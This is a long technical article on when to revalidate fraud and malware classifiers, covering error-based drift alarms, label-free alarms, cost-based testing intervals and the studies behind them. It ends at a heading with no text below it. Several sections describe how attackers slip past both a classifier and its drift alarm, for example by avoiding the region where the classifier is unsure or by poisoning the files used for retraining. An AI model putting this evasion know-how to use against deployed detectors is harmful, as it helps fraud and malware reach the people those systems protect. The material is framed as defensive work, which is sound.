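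A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test over time. The files in the *EMBER2024* challenge set were chosen because several antivirus products at first missed them but later detected them, so a current product that catches them may just be recognising old files. Developers may also train on a published set, or adjust the model until it passes. A model's score on the same set can therefore rise while its performance against opponents who are still adapting stays the same or even falls.

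An old set of attacks is still useful for checking that familiar tricks haven't started working again, as they did in the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. To find new weaknesses, testers have to attack the current model and use its responses to decide what to try next, as an opponent would. They should get the same time and number of attempts for each release, and record how much time and how many attempts they needed for the first success. If the first success took 200 attempts against the old model and 20 against the new one, the new model is probably easier to evade, even if it catches every attack in the old set.

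## Alarms from confirmed errors and outside events

Labels keep arriving between scheduled tests, as chargebacks, customer reports and analysts' verdicts, and an operator can build an alarm from them. For each label, the operator records a 1 if the classifier's decision was wrong and a 0 if it was right. The alarm is a rule for deciding when the 1s are too frequent to be due to chance, and it can trigger a revalidation before the next scheduled test.

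### Two rules for spotting a rise in errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM. It has four steps:

1. After i labelled items, calculate the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s rises to p_min + 2 × s_min, give a warning and start saving the items.
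4. If p + s rises to p_min + 3 × s_min, raise the alarm. If it drops back below the warning level first, discard the saved items.

In the original method, the program responds to an alarm by training a new model on the saved items and restarting its count. A team can use the same alarm to start a revalidation instead.

Suppose a classifier has misclassified 2% of 10,000 items. Then s is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14%, so the warning level is 2.28% and the alarm level is 2.42%.

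DDM averages over everything since its last restart, so a long good spell can hide a recent bad one. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by forgetting old items once they stop resembling new ones:

1. Add the newest 0 or 1 to a window of recent results.
2. Cut the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for many possible cuts.
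3. If the averages differ by more than a bound ε at any cut, report a change and drop the older part.

The usual bound is

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′),

where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ′ is δ divided by the window's length. The user chooses δ, the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step, and the division allows for the many cuts. With 10,000 results in each part and a δ of 0.002, a common setting, errors would have to rise from 2% to about 3.6% before ADWIN reported a change.

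### Why recall needs its own alarm

Both rules can miss a large drop in recall when bad items are rare. Suppose 0.5% of items are bad, and the classifier catches 90% of them with an overall error rate of 2%. In every 10,000 items, it misses 5 bad ones and wrongly flags 195 legitimate ones. If a new trick cuts recall to 50%, the classifier misses 25 bad items instead of 5, but total errors rise only from 200 to 220, or 2.2%.

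DDM's running average rises slowly towards 2.2% while s shrinks. If errors arrive at their average rate, p + s peaks at about 2.23%, below both the warning and alarm levels. A chance run of errors could cause a warning, but an alarm is unlikely. Even if the team counted the next 10,000 items separately, p + s would be 2.35%, enough for a warning but not an alarm.

A longer stable history helps, but only gradually. After 100,000 stable items, DDM would raise the alarm about 100,000 items into the attack, or ten days at 10,000 items a day. ADWIN would need roughly 450,000 items before the change and as many after it.

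The same DDM rule raises an alarm much sooner if the team applies it only to bad items and counts each miss as an error. In the example, the miss rate over the first 50 bad items is 10%, so the alarm level is about 23%. Once recall falls to 50%, p + s passes that level after about 13 more bad items, or six hours of traffic. With 200 earlier bad items instead of 50, DDM needs 23 new ones to raise an alarm, while ADWIN needs about 90.

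Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, give an example in which recall falls while total error stays the same. Of 100 items, 20 are bad. The classifier at first misses 5 of these and wrongly flags 15 legitimate items. Later it misses 15 and wrongly flags 5. It makes 20 errors both times, but recall drops from 75% to 25%. Raising the flagging threshold too far could easily produce this pattern.

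Their remedy, Linear Four Rates, tracks recall, precision and the two matching rates for legitimate items. Each new label updates the two rates it affects, using

new rate = 0.9 × old rate + 0.1 × (1 if the decision was right, 0 if wrong).

The method raises an alarm when any of the four measures leaves the range that simulations show is normal for a stable classifier. With a weight of 0.9, though, recall depends mostly on the last ten or so bad items, so it fluctuates a lot.

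Alarms of this kind did badly in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017), which used streams with 10% bad items. Linear Four Rates and a similar recall alarm raised false alarms that reset the model several times, and a model with no alarm performed best. On some streams recall was already close to zero, so it could hardly fall further. These results are a good reason not to let a recall alarm replace the model automatically. They matter less if the alarm only starts a revalidation, because a false alarm then causes one unnecessary test and leaves the working model in place.

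Separate alarms also help avoid mistaking a rise in fraud for a decline in the classifier. The payment classifier missed 10 frauds and raised 60 false alarms in 10,000 payments. If fraud became ten times as common, it would miss 100 and its error rate would rise from 0.7% to about 1.6%, although it was no worse at recognising fraud. Prati and de Faria tracked recall and the share of legitimate items let through as separate figures. Alarms on total error went off wrongly more often when only the mix of items changed, but theirs did not. A tenfold rise in fraud still deserves attention, but it may not call for a new model.

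A drop in recall is harder to detect from total error when malicious items are rare. In *Fast & Furious*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022) tested a malware detector on 129,000 Android apps, 4% of them malicious. Recall was 86% with a random split and 58% when they trained on the older half and tested on the newer. Accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.2%, but the error rate more than doubled, which could trigger an alarm on total error. If 0.5% of the apps had been malicious, the same loss of recall would have added only 0.14 percentage points to the error rate.

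### False alarms against delay

A stricter alarm needs more evidence, so it fires later. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, start from a classic result on the best possible trade. If false alarms must be at least γ items apart on average, the shortest achievable delay is about

ln γ / D items.

D measures how different the results look after the change. For an error rate that goes from p₀ to p₁,

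D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each item adds D units on average, and the alarm needs ln γ units before it can fire. The table applies the formula to 10,000 items a day, 50 of them bad, with one false alarm every 100 days.

| What the alarm tracks | Change | D | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
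| All errors | 2% to 2.2% | 0.0001 | 140,000 items, or 14 days |
| Misses among bad items | 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 17 bad items, or 8 hours |
| Misses among bad items | 10% to 15% | 0.012 | 700 bad items, or 14 days |

These delays are optimistic because they assume the rule is set in advance for the actual size of the change. DDM's 13 bad items look better than the 17 here only because DDM doesn't limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

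Choosing the right thing to track shortens the delay much more than accepting more false alarms does. The delay depends on the logarithm of γ, so accepting ten times as many false alarms only shortens the delay in the first row from 14 days to 12.

A patient opponent can take advantage of the last row. Cutting recall from 90% to 50% gets about 7 extra bad items through before the alarm, but cutting it only to 85% gets about 35 through, because the alarm takes much longer. Ramtin and colleagues show that an opponent who knows γ and keeps the change small enough can make the delay grow in proportion to γ. Detecting the attack then takes about as long as raising a false alarm, which makes the alarm useless.

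Published tests don't settle which rule is best. In *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), DDM raised an alarm in 80% of simulated streams where nothing had changed, and no setting that Oda tried stopped this. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of one kind of drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) found nearly the reverse on 16 data sets. ADWIN was among the fastest rules and the most prone to false alarms, while DDM was slower but raised fewer false alarms.

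The classifier whose errors the rule tracks may be part of the explanation. On one stream, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM raised false alarms 238,000 items apart with a simple Bayes classifier, but 1,400 apart with a decision tree. A team therefore can't take its false-alarm rate from a benchmark and should replay its own labelled history through the rule before relying on it.

Tuning a detection rule's settings also helps. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted changes into seven real data sets and tested each rule on each data set with settings chosen using the other six. Most of the 14 rules did better than with default settings, though nearly all were worse at detecting gradual changes than sudden ones.

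How many times a team has to revalidate also depends on which rule it chooses. Ceschin and colleagues retrained a malware detector at each alarm, on the 129,000 apps and on a second collection of 284,000.

| Rule | Alarms, first collection | F1 | Alarms, second collection | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 3 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.74 |
| ADWIN | 13 | 0.89 | 33 | 0.74 |
| KSWIN, which compares recent results with older ones | 2 | 0.88 | 70 | 0.67 |
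| EDDM, which tracks the gap between errors | 20 | 0.87 | 73 | 0.42 |

On the second collection, ADWIN triggered eight times as many retrainings as DDM, with almost no gain. EDDM probably did poorly because the model was repeatedly replaced with one trained on little data. The malware detector also learned from every new app between alarms, with the correct label supplied immediately, so the F1 scores don't isolate the benefit of the alarms.

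### Adding the label delay

An alarm based on confirmed errors has no evidence of a change until the labels arrive, so the label delay adds to the detection delay. Oda measured this for the rule he proposed, which needed 1,300 items to detect a change when labels came at once, 2,300 when they came 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 items late.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how label delays affect an alarm set to fire when precision drops by more than 5%. In a simulation covering about a month, the alarm fired soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, and several steps late when they took a week. When labels took a month, the alarm did not fire before the simulation ended.

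*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days late and concludes that DDM and ADWIN can't be used there in their original form. Kalný and colleagues have similar doubts about malware. Their view is too pessimistic if the alarm is only one of several triggers, but waiting for labels does cause most of the delay. With labels 30 days late, the recall alarm in the example takes a little over 30 days, and only the last eight hours depend on the rule, so replacing DDM with a better detector would hardly shorten the wait.

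Reviewing a random sample labels each item sooner than waiting for its chargeback, but at 80 reviews a day, finding 17 bad items takes about six weeks, which is longer than the chargebacks would take to arrive.

Early customer reports offer a better shortcut if the team compares payments of the same age. Suppose customers report 20% of missed frauds within a week. Each day, the team counts the fraud reports received so far on unflagged payments made exactly a week earlier. That count averages 1 when the classifier misses 5 frauds a day and 5 when it misses 25. If the team triggers a revalidation at a count of 5, chance will cause a false alarm about once in nine months, and a drop in recall this large will usually set off the alarm about nine days after it begins. The count also rises if fraud becomes more common or customers report it sooner, so the revalidation has to establish the cause.

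### Events that come before the statistics

Some warnings don't depend on counting errors. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that outside early-warning sources can make certain changes partly predictable, and an operator can know about other changes because it causes them. The table lists five events that justify an early test.

| Event | What it can reveal early | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| The team changes the model or threshold | Extra misses, and the point at which opponents start adapting | Items whose decision changed |
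| The company adds a product or payment route | Items unlike any in the training data | A sample from the new route alone |
| Several customers make similar complaints | Misses whose labels haven't settled | The items they name, and others like them |
| Somebody publishes an evasion tool | A trick that any opponent can now copy | Known bad items altered with the tool |
| A similar company suffers an attack | A method that may arrive next | Recent traffic that resembles the attack |

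Overall statistics can be slow to reveal a problem with a new payment route. Suppose the route carries 5% of all fraud and the classifier catches only 20% of the fraud there. Overall recall falls from 90% to 86.5%, and by the formula above, even the best alarm would need about four weeks of labelled frauds to detect the drop. A test of the new route alone would find the problem with a few dozen frauds. Because the team knows the launch date, it also knows when to run this test.

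Testing a classifier on the day its model or threshold changes catches mistakes such as a threshold set too high. A later test is still needed to measure how opponents have responded.

Complaints are most useful when they share a detail, such as a shop or the wording of a message. Three complaints about one shop can justify checking all its recent payments, even if the total number of complaints is normal.

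When someone publishes an evasion tool, the team can test its classifier without waiting for an attack. The team can use the tool to disguise known bad items, as Zhu and colleagues did with ransomware, and see how many get through. A poor result gives the team a chance to prepare a fix, though it doesn't prove that anybody is using the tool yet.

An incident at a similar company is a strong warning if opponents share tools, as the Twitter account sellers probably did. A company that heard about one seller's new method could have checked whether other sellers were using it. But the news can arrive late, because the other company has to notice the attack and be willing to talk about it.

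The case for event triggers rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark has a setting that gives credit for alarms raised before drift begins, since an outside event could provide advance warning. They set it to zero throughout because simulated changes come with no such warning. Operators can gather their own evidence by recording each event, the test it prompted and whether the test found a problem. If tests after complaints keep finding problems and tests after news reports never do, the team can re-test more readily after complaints and less readily after news reports.

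## Alarms that need no labels, and how opponents avoid them

Before any labels arrive, an operator can track the mix of incoming items, the scores the classifier gives them, and how much each item differs from the training data. An alarm based on any of these could go off within days, while one based on confirmed errors has to wait for labels. But the earlier alarm detects only change, which may or may not mean the classifier is making more errors.

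Scores are the easiest of these to monitor. The payment classifier flags 100 payments a day, 40 of them fraudulent. If a new trick halves the number of frauds it catches, it flags 80. A daily count of 100 typically varies by about 10, so one day at 80 is weak evidence of a problem, but a total of 320 over four days, instead of 400, would be unlikely to happen by chance. The operator would have a warning within a week. However, the count would also fall to 80 if fraud had halved and the classifier were working as well as before.

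### Comparing batches of inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far two batches of items differ across all their features at once. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical items and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two items and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. For an old batch and a new one,

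MMD² = (average k between pairs of old items) + (average k between pairs of new items) − 2 × (average k between an old item and a new one).

If nothing has changed, old items resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2.

To find out whether a difference of 0.2 is large, the program repeatedly shuffles all the items into two random batches and counts how often they differ by at least that much. It raises the alarm if this happens in less than a chosen share of the shuffles. If that share is 5%, about one stable batch in 20 will cause a false alarm.

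A one-class support vector machine works differently. It draws a boundary around the bulk of one batch, without using labels, and then counts how many later items fall outside. The alarm follows the ratio

r = outliers / inliers.

If 5 of the first 50 items fall outside the boundary, r is 5/45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 do, r is 15/35, or 0.43. That increase of 0.32 would set off an alarm with a threshold of 0.2, and the program would then redraw the boundary around the new batch.

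A clustering alarm sorts the items from two consecutive batches into groups and measures how compact and well separated the groups are. If an item's average distance is a to its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is normally 1 − a/b. The alarm treats a jump in the average score from one pair of batches to the next as drift.

The choice of reference batch matters for all of these alarms. An alarm that compares each batch only with the previous one can miss a slow change, because every step is small. Comparing each batch with a fixed one from the training period solves this problem, but the alarm will then also respond to ordinary changes in the data that build up over years.

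### Items that fit their class badly

Conformal evaluation checks one prediction at a time. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, applied it to ageing malware detectors, and Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, worked out why it is effective and made it much cheaper to run. Their version is called Transcendent. The method has four steps:

1. The classifier assigns a new item to a class, such as "legitimate".
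2. A "nonconformity" score measures how unlike that class's past examples the item is. One option is its distance from the class average.
3. The item's credibility is the share of those past examples that fit the class at least as badly as the new item does.
4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the program rejects the prediction and sets the item aside for an analyst.

If only 20 of 1,000 legitimate apps in the training data fit their class as badly as the new app does, the new app's credibility is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, it would go to an analyst.

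The method can also use a second number, called confidence, which is 1 minus the best credibility the item would have in any other class. For example, an app with a credibility of 0.02 as legitimate and 0.01 as malware has a confidence of 0.99, even though it resembles neither class. A classifier that has to choose between two classes can likewise give a high probability to an app unlike anything in its training data. Barbero and colleagues report that the original Transcend did significantly better than rejecting predictions with a low probability.

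Setting items aside doesn't repair the classifier, and it can create a lot of work. In *TESSERACT*, Transcendent set aside 29,391 apps over 48 months, about 15% of the total, and raised Drebin's AUT from 0.496 to 0.537. Analysts who checked 80 apps a day would need a year to check them all. Retraining Drebin instead, on 1,993 apps labelled over the same period, raised its AUT to 0.632.

Rejection helped the neural network in the same study much more, raising its AUT from 0.489 to 0.613 while setting aside 35,127 apps. Over the first 24 months, its AUT with rejection was 0.779, about the same as the 0.775 it reached when researchers labelled a quarter of all new apps every month. Rejection can be worthwhile, but a team has to test it on its own classifier.

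A rising number of rejections can also trigger revalidation, but the normal number depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. When the researchers raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 55%, Transcendent rejected only 10,891 apps. A team that retrains its classifier has to work out the normal number of rejections again before it can interpret the count.

### Alarms against retraining at every batch

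In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team can use alarms like these to decide when to retrain. They took 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, put each family in date order and split it into batches of 50. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of families, they trained classifiers to distinguish a changing family from a comparison family. They compared never retraining, retraining at every batch, and retraining only when an alarm went off.

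The results are for a neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs. For each alarm, the researchers used a setting from the middle of those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and retraining.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Saving in retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | All |
| At every batch | 0.967 | None |
| On a clustering alarm | 0.948 | About 58% |
| On a one-class alarm | 0.949 | Over 65% |
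| On an MMD alarm | 0.938 | Over 69% |

The alarms kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with well under half as many retrainings. The one-class alarm was by far the quickest to run because it redraws its boundary only after an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD may respond to statistical changes that do not affect a classifier, but they did not test this.

The one-class alarm went off at roughly one batch in three, but the study did not compare it with a classifier retrained at every third batch. That comparison would be the most useful one for choosing between a fixed schedule and alarms. Without it, the good result could come from well-timed alarms or simply from retraining fairly often. Dasari's simulation did limit the number of retrainings, and there a fixed schedule usually beat the alarms.

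The conditions were also favourable in several ways:

- Each classifier learned from 30 samples of the changing family and was tested on the next 20, with every label available immediately.
- The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test samples, because the batches were too small to hold any back. They describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. They also picked the alarm settings from the same test results.
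- The samples from the comparison family never changed, so only half of the problem drifted.
- The task was to tell two malware families apart, and not to tell malware from harmless apps.

The last condition matters most for an alarm that is supposed to need no labels, because each alarm received samples from only one malware family, which somebody must already have identified. A detector in use receives a mixture of mostly harmless software, where a popular new kind of game could change the inputs more than any malware does. The results are encouraging for data already sorted by family, but they are little help in estimating how often an alarm would go off in live traffic.

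### False alarms and silent failures

Label-free alarms can go off when a change is harmless, and they can miss a harmful change that leaves the inputs looking the same.

Harmless changes are common. A sale, a holiday or a new phone model changes what customers do without making fraud harder to recognise. In Dasari's payment data, many features had shifted with no consistent loss of performance. Even with no shift, a separate test on each of the 428 features at the 5% level would produce about 21 false alarms. Large samples cause more needless alarms, because a test on millions of items will detect differences too small to affect any decision.

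One remedy is to watch only the region where a change could alter decisions. An earlier method by Sethi and Kantardzic, margin density drift detection (MD3), tracks the share of items the classifier is unsure about. A wave of borderline apps raises this share, but a new game that the classifier confidently accepts does not. They report that on ordinary drift, MD3 performed about as well as an alarm that used every label, and raised fewer false alarms than a method that compared whole input distributions.

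None of these refinements helps with the silent failures. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that has the same features as harmless apps, which the classifier will get wrong even if the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose 200 payments a day look identical to a fraud classifier and 2 of them are fraudulent. If the frauds rise to 20 and the genuine payments fall to 180, ten times as many frauds get through, but there are still 200 payments with the same features. MMD, the outlier ratio, the scores and the credibility values are all calculated from those features, so none of them changes, and only labels can reveal the extra fraud.

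### Opponents who avoid the uncertain region

An opponent can deliberately cause a failure that raises no alarm, which ordinary drift does only by accident. MD3 depends on new attacks falling where the classifier is unsure. An opponent who has sent enough test items can work out roughly where that region is and use only attacks that the classifier confidently accepts.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated such an opponent. It sent test items to the classifier, trained an imitation of the classifier on the answers, and discarded any attack that the imitation classified with low confidence. On four data sets with one attack each, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply and MD3 never raised an alarm.

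A stricter classifier can make this problem worse. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, argue that a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of items is harder to get past, but that opponents can learn more precisely from its answers what legitimate items look like. The attacks that do get through then closely resemble legitimate traffic and are hard to find. A stricter classifier can therefore delay the first successful attack but increase how long attacks go undetected after it.

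Their solution is to keep some useful information out of the classifier's answers. Suppose legitimate items have two features, both equal to 1, and malicious items have both equal to 0. If the classifier checks both features, an opponent learns to set both to 1, and the attack looks exactly like a legitimate item. If the classifier checks only the first, the opponent can't learn from its answers that the second matters, and many attacks will still have the second set to 0.

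The Predict-Detect design turns this into an alarm:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate good items from bad, and deal them out in turn to two models, so that each gets a fair share of the useful ones.
2. Let the first model make all the decisions. Keep the second model's answers secret.
3. Track how often the two models disagree. Normally they rarely do, but an attack designed to beat the first model will often fail to convince the second.
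4. If the disagreement rate moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, label a batch of new items.
5. If accuracy on that batch has really dropped, retrain both models. Otherwise, treat it as a false alarm.

The last two steps amount to a small revalidation, which the alarm triggers but whose result it doesn't determine. The table gives accuracy on a data set of phishing and legitimate web pages, with one simulated attack and with five in a row. The figures in brackets are the share of items that needed labels.

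| Method | One attack | Five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm, no retraining | 68.9% (0%) | 50.7% (0%) |
| MD3 | 68.5% (0%) | 62.4% (2%) |
| Predict-Detect, same division of features throughout | 90.1% (4.2%) | 93.1% (6%) |
| Predict-Detect, new division after each retraining | 91.3% (2.5%) | 94.7% (5%) |
| Error alarm with every label available at once | 93.8% (100%) | 95.7% (100%) |

The longer test included 20 attacks across the four data sets. Predict-Detect responded to all of them, with about four false alarms when it kept the same division of features and none when it made a new one. MD3 raised only four alarms in total. Dividing the features again gave slightly better accuracy but moved some of the hidden features into the model that opponents can test. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that a patient opponent could collect information about these features over several rounds.

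Hiding features lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. On the phishing pages, a model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two models with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. On one set of spam the gap was smaller, 96.2% against 95.9%, because many of its 499 features carried overlapping information. Hiding fewer features would reduce the loss, but with only 10% of them hidden, false alarms appeared on two of the four data sets. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

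Attacks were easier to detect in the main tests because half of all items were malicious. With 50 frauds in 10,000 payments, the signal is much weaker. If the two models normally disagreed on 200 payments a day, an attack that made them disagree on every fraud would raise this to at most 250, and a change in customers' habits could do the same.

Disagreement between models is still a good guide to which items to label. In a simulated stream with 5% malicious items, the researchers labelled 25 of the 500 items that followed an alarm. When they chose items at random, 4% of the labelled items were malicious, and the F1 over the whole stream was 0.66. When they gave priority to items on which the models disagreed, 48% were malicious and F1 was 0.84. A team that wants to estimate recall from such a sample has to weight the items, because some were more likely to be chosen than others.

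The design also assumes that opponents learn mainly from the classifier's answers. An opponent who copies a genuine email almost word for word, or takes over a real customer's account, reproduces many of the hidden features without knowing which ones they are. The two models would then agree on the wrong answer.

### Fooling the classifier and the alarm together

Some malware detection teams already use drift detectors to choose which files an analyst should examine. To evade these teams, a malicious file has to pass the classifier without looking unusual to the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests how hard it is to do both.

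In most of the experiments, analysts examined the 500 most unusual files in a month, which was 8% of the files in one collection and 12% in the other. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the defender's training data and used it to build imitations of the defender's models. It then looked for a single alteration that would work on any malicious file. The alteration could add features to a file but not remove any, since removing parts of a program might break it.

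Larger alterations generally fooled the classifier more often, but their effect on the combined defence was less predictable. CADE, one of the drift detectors, measures how far a file is from the typical members of each class. Making an already large alteration larger could reduce the attacker's overall success against CADE, because the file began to look unlike anything in the training data. The attacker had to find a change large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to keep the file looking ordinary.

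Transcendent behaved differently because the study based its nonconformity score on distance from the boundary between the classes. A file pushed far onto the legitimate side of that boundary counts as a good fit even if no legitimate file looks like it. Attacks aimed only at the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE, and better still when Transcendent took its measurements from a network of the same kind as the classifier. A team that wants an independent warning should measure resemblance to real examples and avoid building the alarm from the model that makes the decisions.

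Alarms can also give opponents a way to influence the training data. If a team retrains on the most unusual files it receives, an opponent can submit harmless files containing a chosen pattern, so that the new model associates the pattern with legitimate software. Yang and colleagues found that this attack worked very well against the classifier alone. Adding more of these files sometimes made the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together, because the retrained detector placed files with the pattern further from normal ones. This protection was a side effect of one type of model, so relying on it would be unwise.

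These experiments altered the lists of features that describe each file, and the simulated attacker could add any feature to an Android app's list. Building working malware with those features would be harder. But the simulated attacker received no feedback from the defender, whereas a real one can submit a file, see what happens and try again.

A team can test its alarm alongside the classifier when it runs purpose-made attacks. For each disguised item that gets past the classifier, the testers record whether the alarm would have marked it as unusual. They then mix enough of these items into normal traffic to imitate a campaign and check whether the alarm goes off. If most campaigns that beat the classifier also fail to trigger the alarm, a month without alarms is not a reason to postpone the next scheduled test, because that test may be the first to reveal an attack.

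## Choosing an interval from costs

Even with alarms in place, the operator still needs scheduled tests and has to decide how far apart to space them. The best interval minimizes the sum of the cost of testing and the harm from undetected failures. Once the operator has estimated how failures begin and how much they cost, finding that interval takes a line or two of algebra.

### Gradual decay

Suppose a revalidation costs K and, together with any repair, returns the classifier to full strength. Losses then grow by a dollars each day, so after t days the classifier is losing about a × t a day. Over an interval of T days the losses add up to aT²/2. Spreading everything over the T days gives

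cost per day = K/T + aT/2.

The testing cost K/T falls as the interval gets longer, and the loss aT/2 rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2K/a).

If a revalidation costs $20,000 and daily losses grow by $1,000 each day, the best interval is √40, or about 6.3 days. Testing and losses together then cost about $6,300 a day, half of it for testing. Waiting twice as long or half as long raises that total by only 25%, but waiting a month would make it about two and a half times as high.

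The formula assumes that losses grow linearly, but real detectors often don't degrade that way. Drebin's performance, for example, held fairly steady for three quarters and then dropped.

### Sudden evasions

An opponent who finds a working trick causes a jump in losses. Let such evasions start at random, r per day on average, and let each cost L a day until the next revalidation finds and stops it. An interval of T days contains rT evasions on average, and each runs for about T/2 days, so

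cost per day = K/T + rLT/2, and the best T = √(2K/(rL)).

If revalidation costs $5,000, one evasion occurs every 60 days and each evasion loses $6,000 a day, the best interval is 10 days. Testing and undetected evasion then each cost $500 a day. If a classifier faces both gradual decay and sudden evasions, their harms add up and the best interval is √(2K/(a + rL)).

The hardest number to estimate is usually r. A team that found six evasions last year would estimate about one every 60 days, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be from 2 to 13 a year. The best interval would then range from 17 days at the lowest rate to 7 days at the highest. Because the best interval depends on the square root of r, an estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of two raises the total cost by only about 6%. The team's records also leave out evasions that nobody found, which makes the calculated interval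 too long.

The formula assumes that repairs are immediate. If testing and fixing take 28 days, each evasion causes another 28 days of losses, which adds $2,800 a day to the average cost whatever the interval. That is nearly three times the $1,000 a day that depends on the interval, so this team would gain more from faster repairs than from a better interval. Slow releases can also disrupt the schedule. In Dasari's simulation, a new retraining couldn't start while an earlier one was in progress, so when training and release took longer than the planned gap, the model got about half its scheduled retrainings.

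### Older work on inspecting machines

Engineers have faced the same problem with equipment such as safety valves, whose failures can go unnoticed until an inspection. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, lists the usual assumptions: only inspections reveal failures, inspections are always correct, take no time and do no harm, and a failed system stays failed until repaired. Testing a classifier takes time and can give the wrong answer, so results from these models apply to classifiers only approximately.

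Barlow and Hunter showed in 1960 that evenly spaced inspections are best when the chance of failure stays constant. In the notation used here, their exact interval solves

e^(rT) − rT − 1 = rK/L,

which gives 9.7 days in the evasion example. They minimised the cost up to the discovery of a single failure. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, analyses a model that maximises profit per day over many failures and repairs, and its equation gives 10.6 days. The square-root answer of 10 days is exact if several evasions can run at once and their losses add up.

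These differences are too small to matter here, but they grow when testing is very expensive. One of Leung's machines earns $1,000 a day and fails every 100 days on average. If an inspection costs $100, the exact interval is 4.66 days and the square-root formula gives 4.59. If an inspection costs $90,000, the exact interval is 468 days and the formula gives 138.

A classifier's chance of failure probably isn't constant, because opponents need time to adapt after a release. When failure becomes more likely with age, the gaps between inspections should shrink. In an example from *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988), a system lasts 200 time units on average, and the best schedule inspects it after 123 units, then after another 77, 70 and 67. Three simpler scheduling methods cost at most 0.5% more, so a team doesn't need the best schedule.

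Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) gives a version of this rule in which the number of inspections per day should be proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If evasions are four times as likely in the month after opponents start adapting to a release, the team should test twice as often that month.

Kaio and Osaki also allow for inspections that miss a failure. If a test misses an evasion with probability b, the evasion may last through several intervals, and the best interval is multiplied by √((1 − b)/(1 + b)). With b at 20%, the 10-day interval becomes 8.2 days. This assumes that each test has a fresh chance of finding the evasion, which isn't true if the test set doesn't contain the new trick, because every run will then miss it.

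### Combining the calendar with alarms

Some machines show symptoms a while after they fail. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies when to inspect such a system, since either the symptoms or an inspection can reveal the failure. A classifier's alarms are like those symptoms. If they promptly catch a share q of evasions, the calendar only has to find the rest, and the best interval becomes

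T = √(2K/((1 − q)rL)),

which is the old interval divided by √(1 − q). At q = 0.75, the 10 days double to 20.

The longer interval is best only if the alarms keep working. If opponents learn to avoid them, as the simulated attackers did with MD3, q falls to zero and the best interval returns to 10 days. The table shows the daily cost of calendar tests and of evasions that the alarms miss.

| Calendar interval | Alarms catch 75% | Alarms catch none |
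|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $625 | $1,000 |
| 14 days | $532 | $1,057 |
| 20 days | $500 | $1,250 |

A team that moves to a 20-day interval saves $125 a day while the alarms work but loses $250 a day once they stop. A 14-day interval costs about 6% more than the best interval in either case, so it is a sensible compromise for a team that doesn't fully trust its alarms.

The table leaves out tests triggered by alarms. At $5,000 per test, one false alarm a month adds about $167 a day, more than the longer interval saves. False alarms can be far more frequent. In Dasari's trials of ADWIN on the public payment data, false alarms used up every available retraining before the midpoint of the data in 51 of 54 settings.

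Calendar tests also show whether q has changed. With these figures, they should find an evasion that the alarms missed about once every eight months. Finding two in one quarter would be unusual and would be a good reason to return to a 10-day interval until the team knows why. An alarm counts towards q only if it is quick. One that relies on chargebacks arriving 30 days later adds almost nothing to a 10-day calendar whose tests use freshly reviewed items.

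### CARA: comparing staleness with the price of retraining

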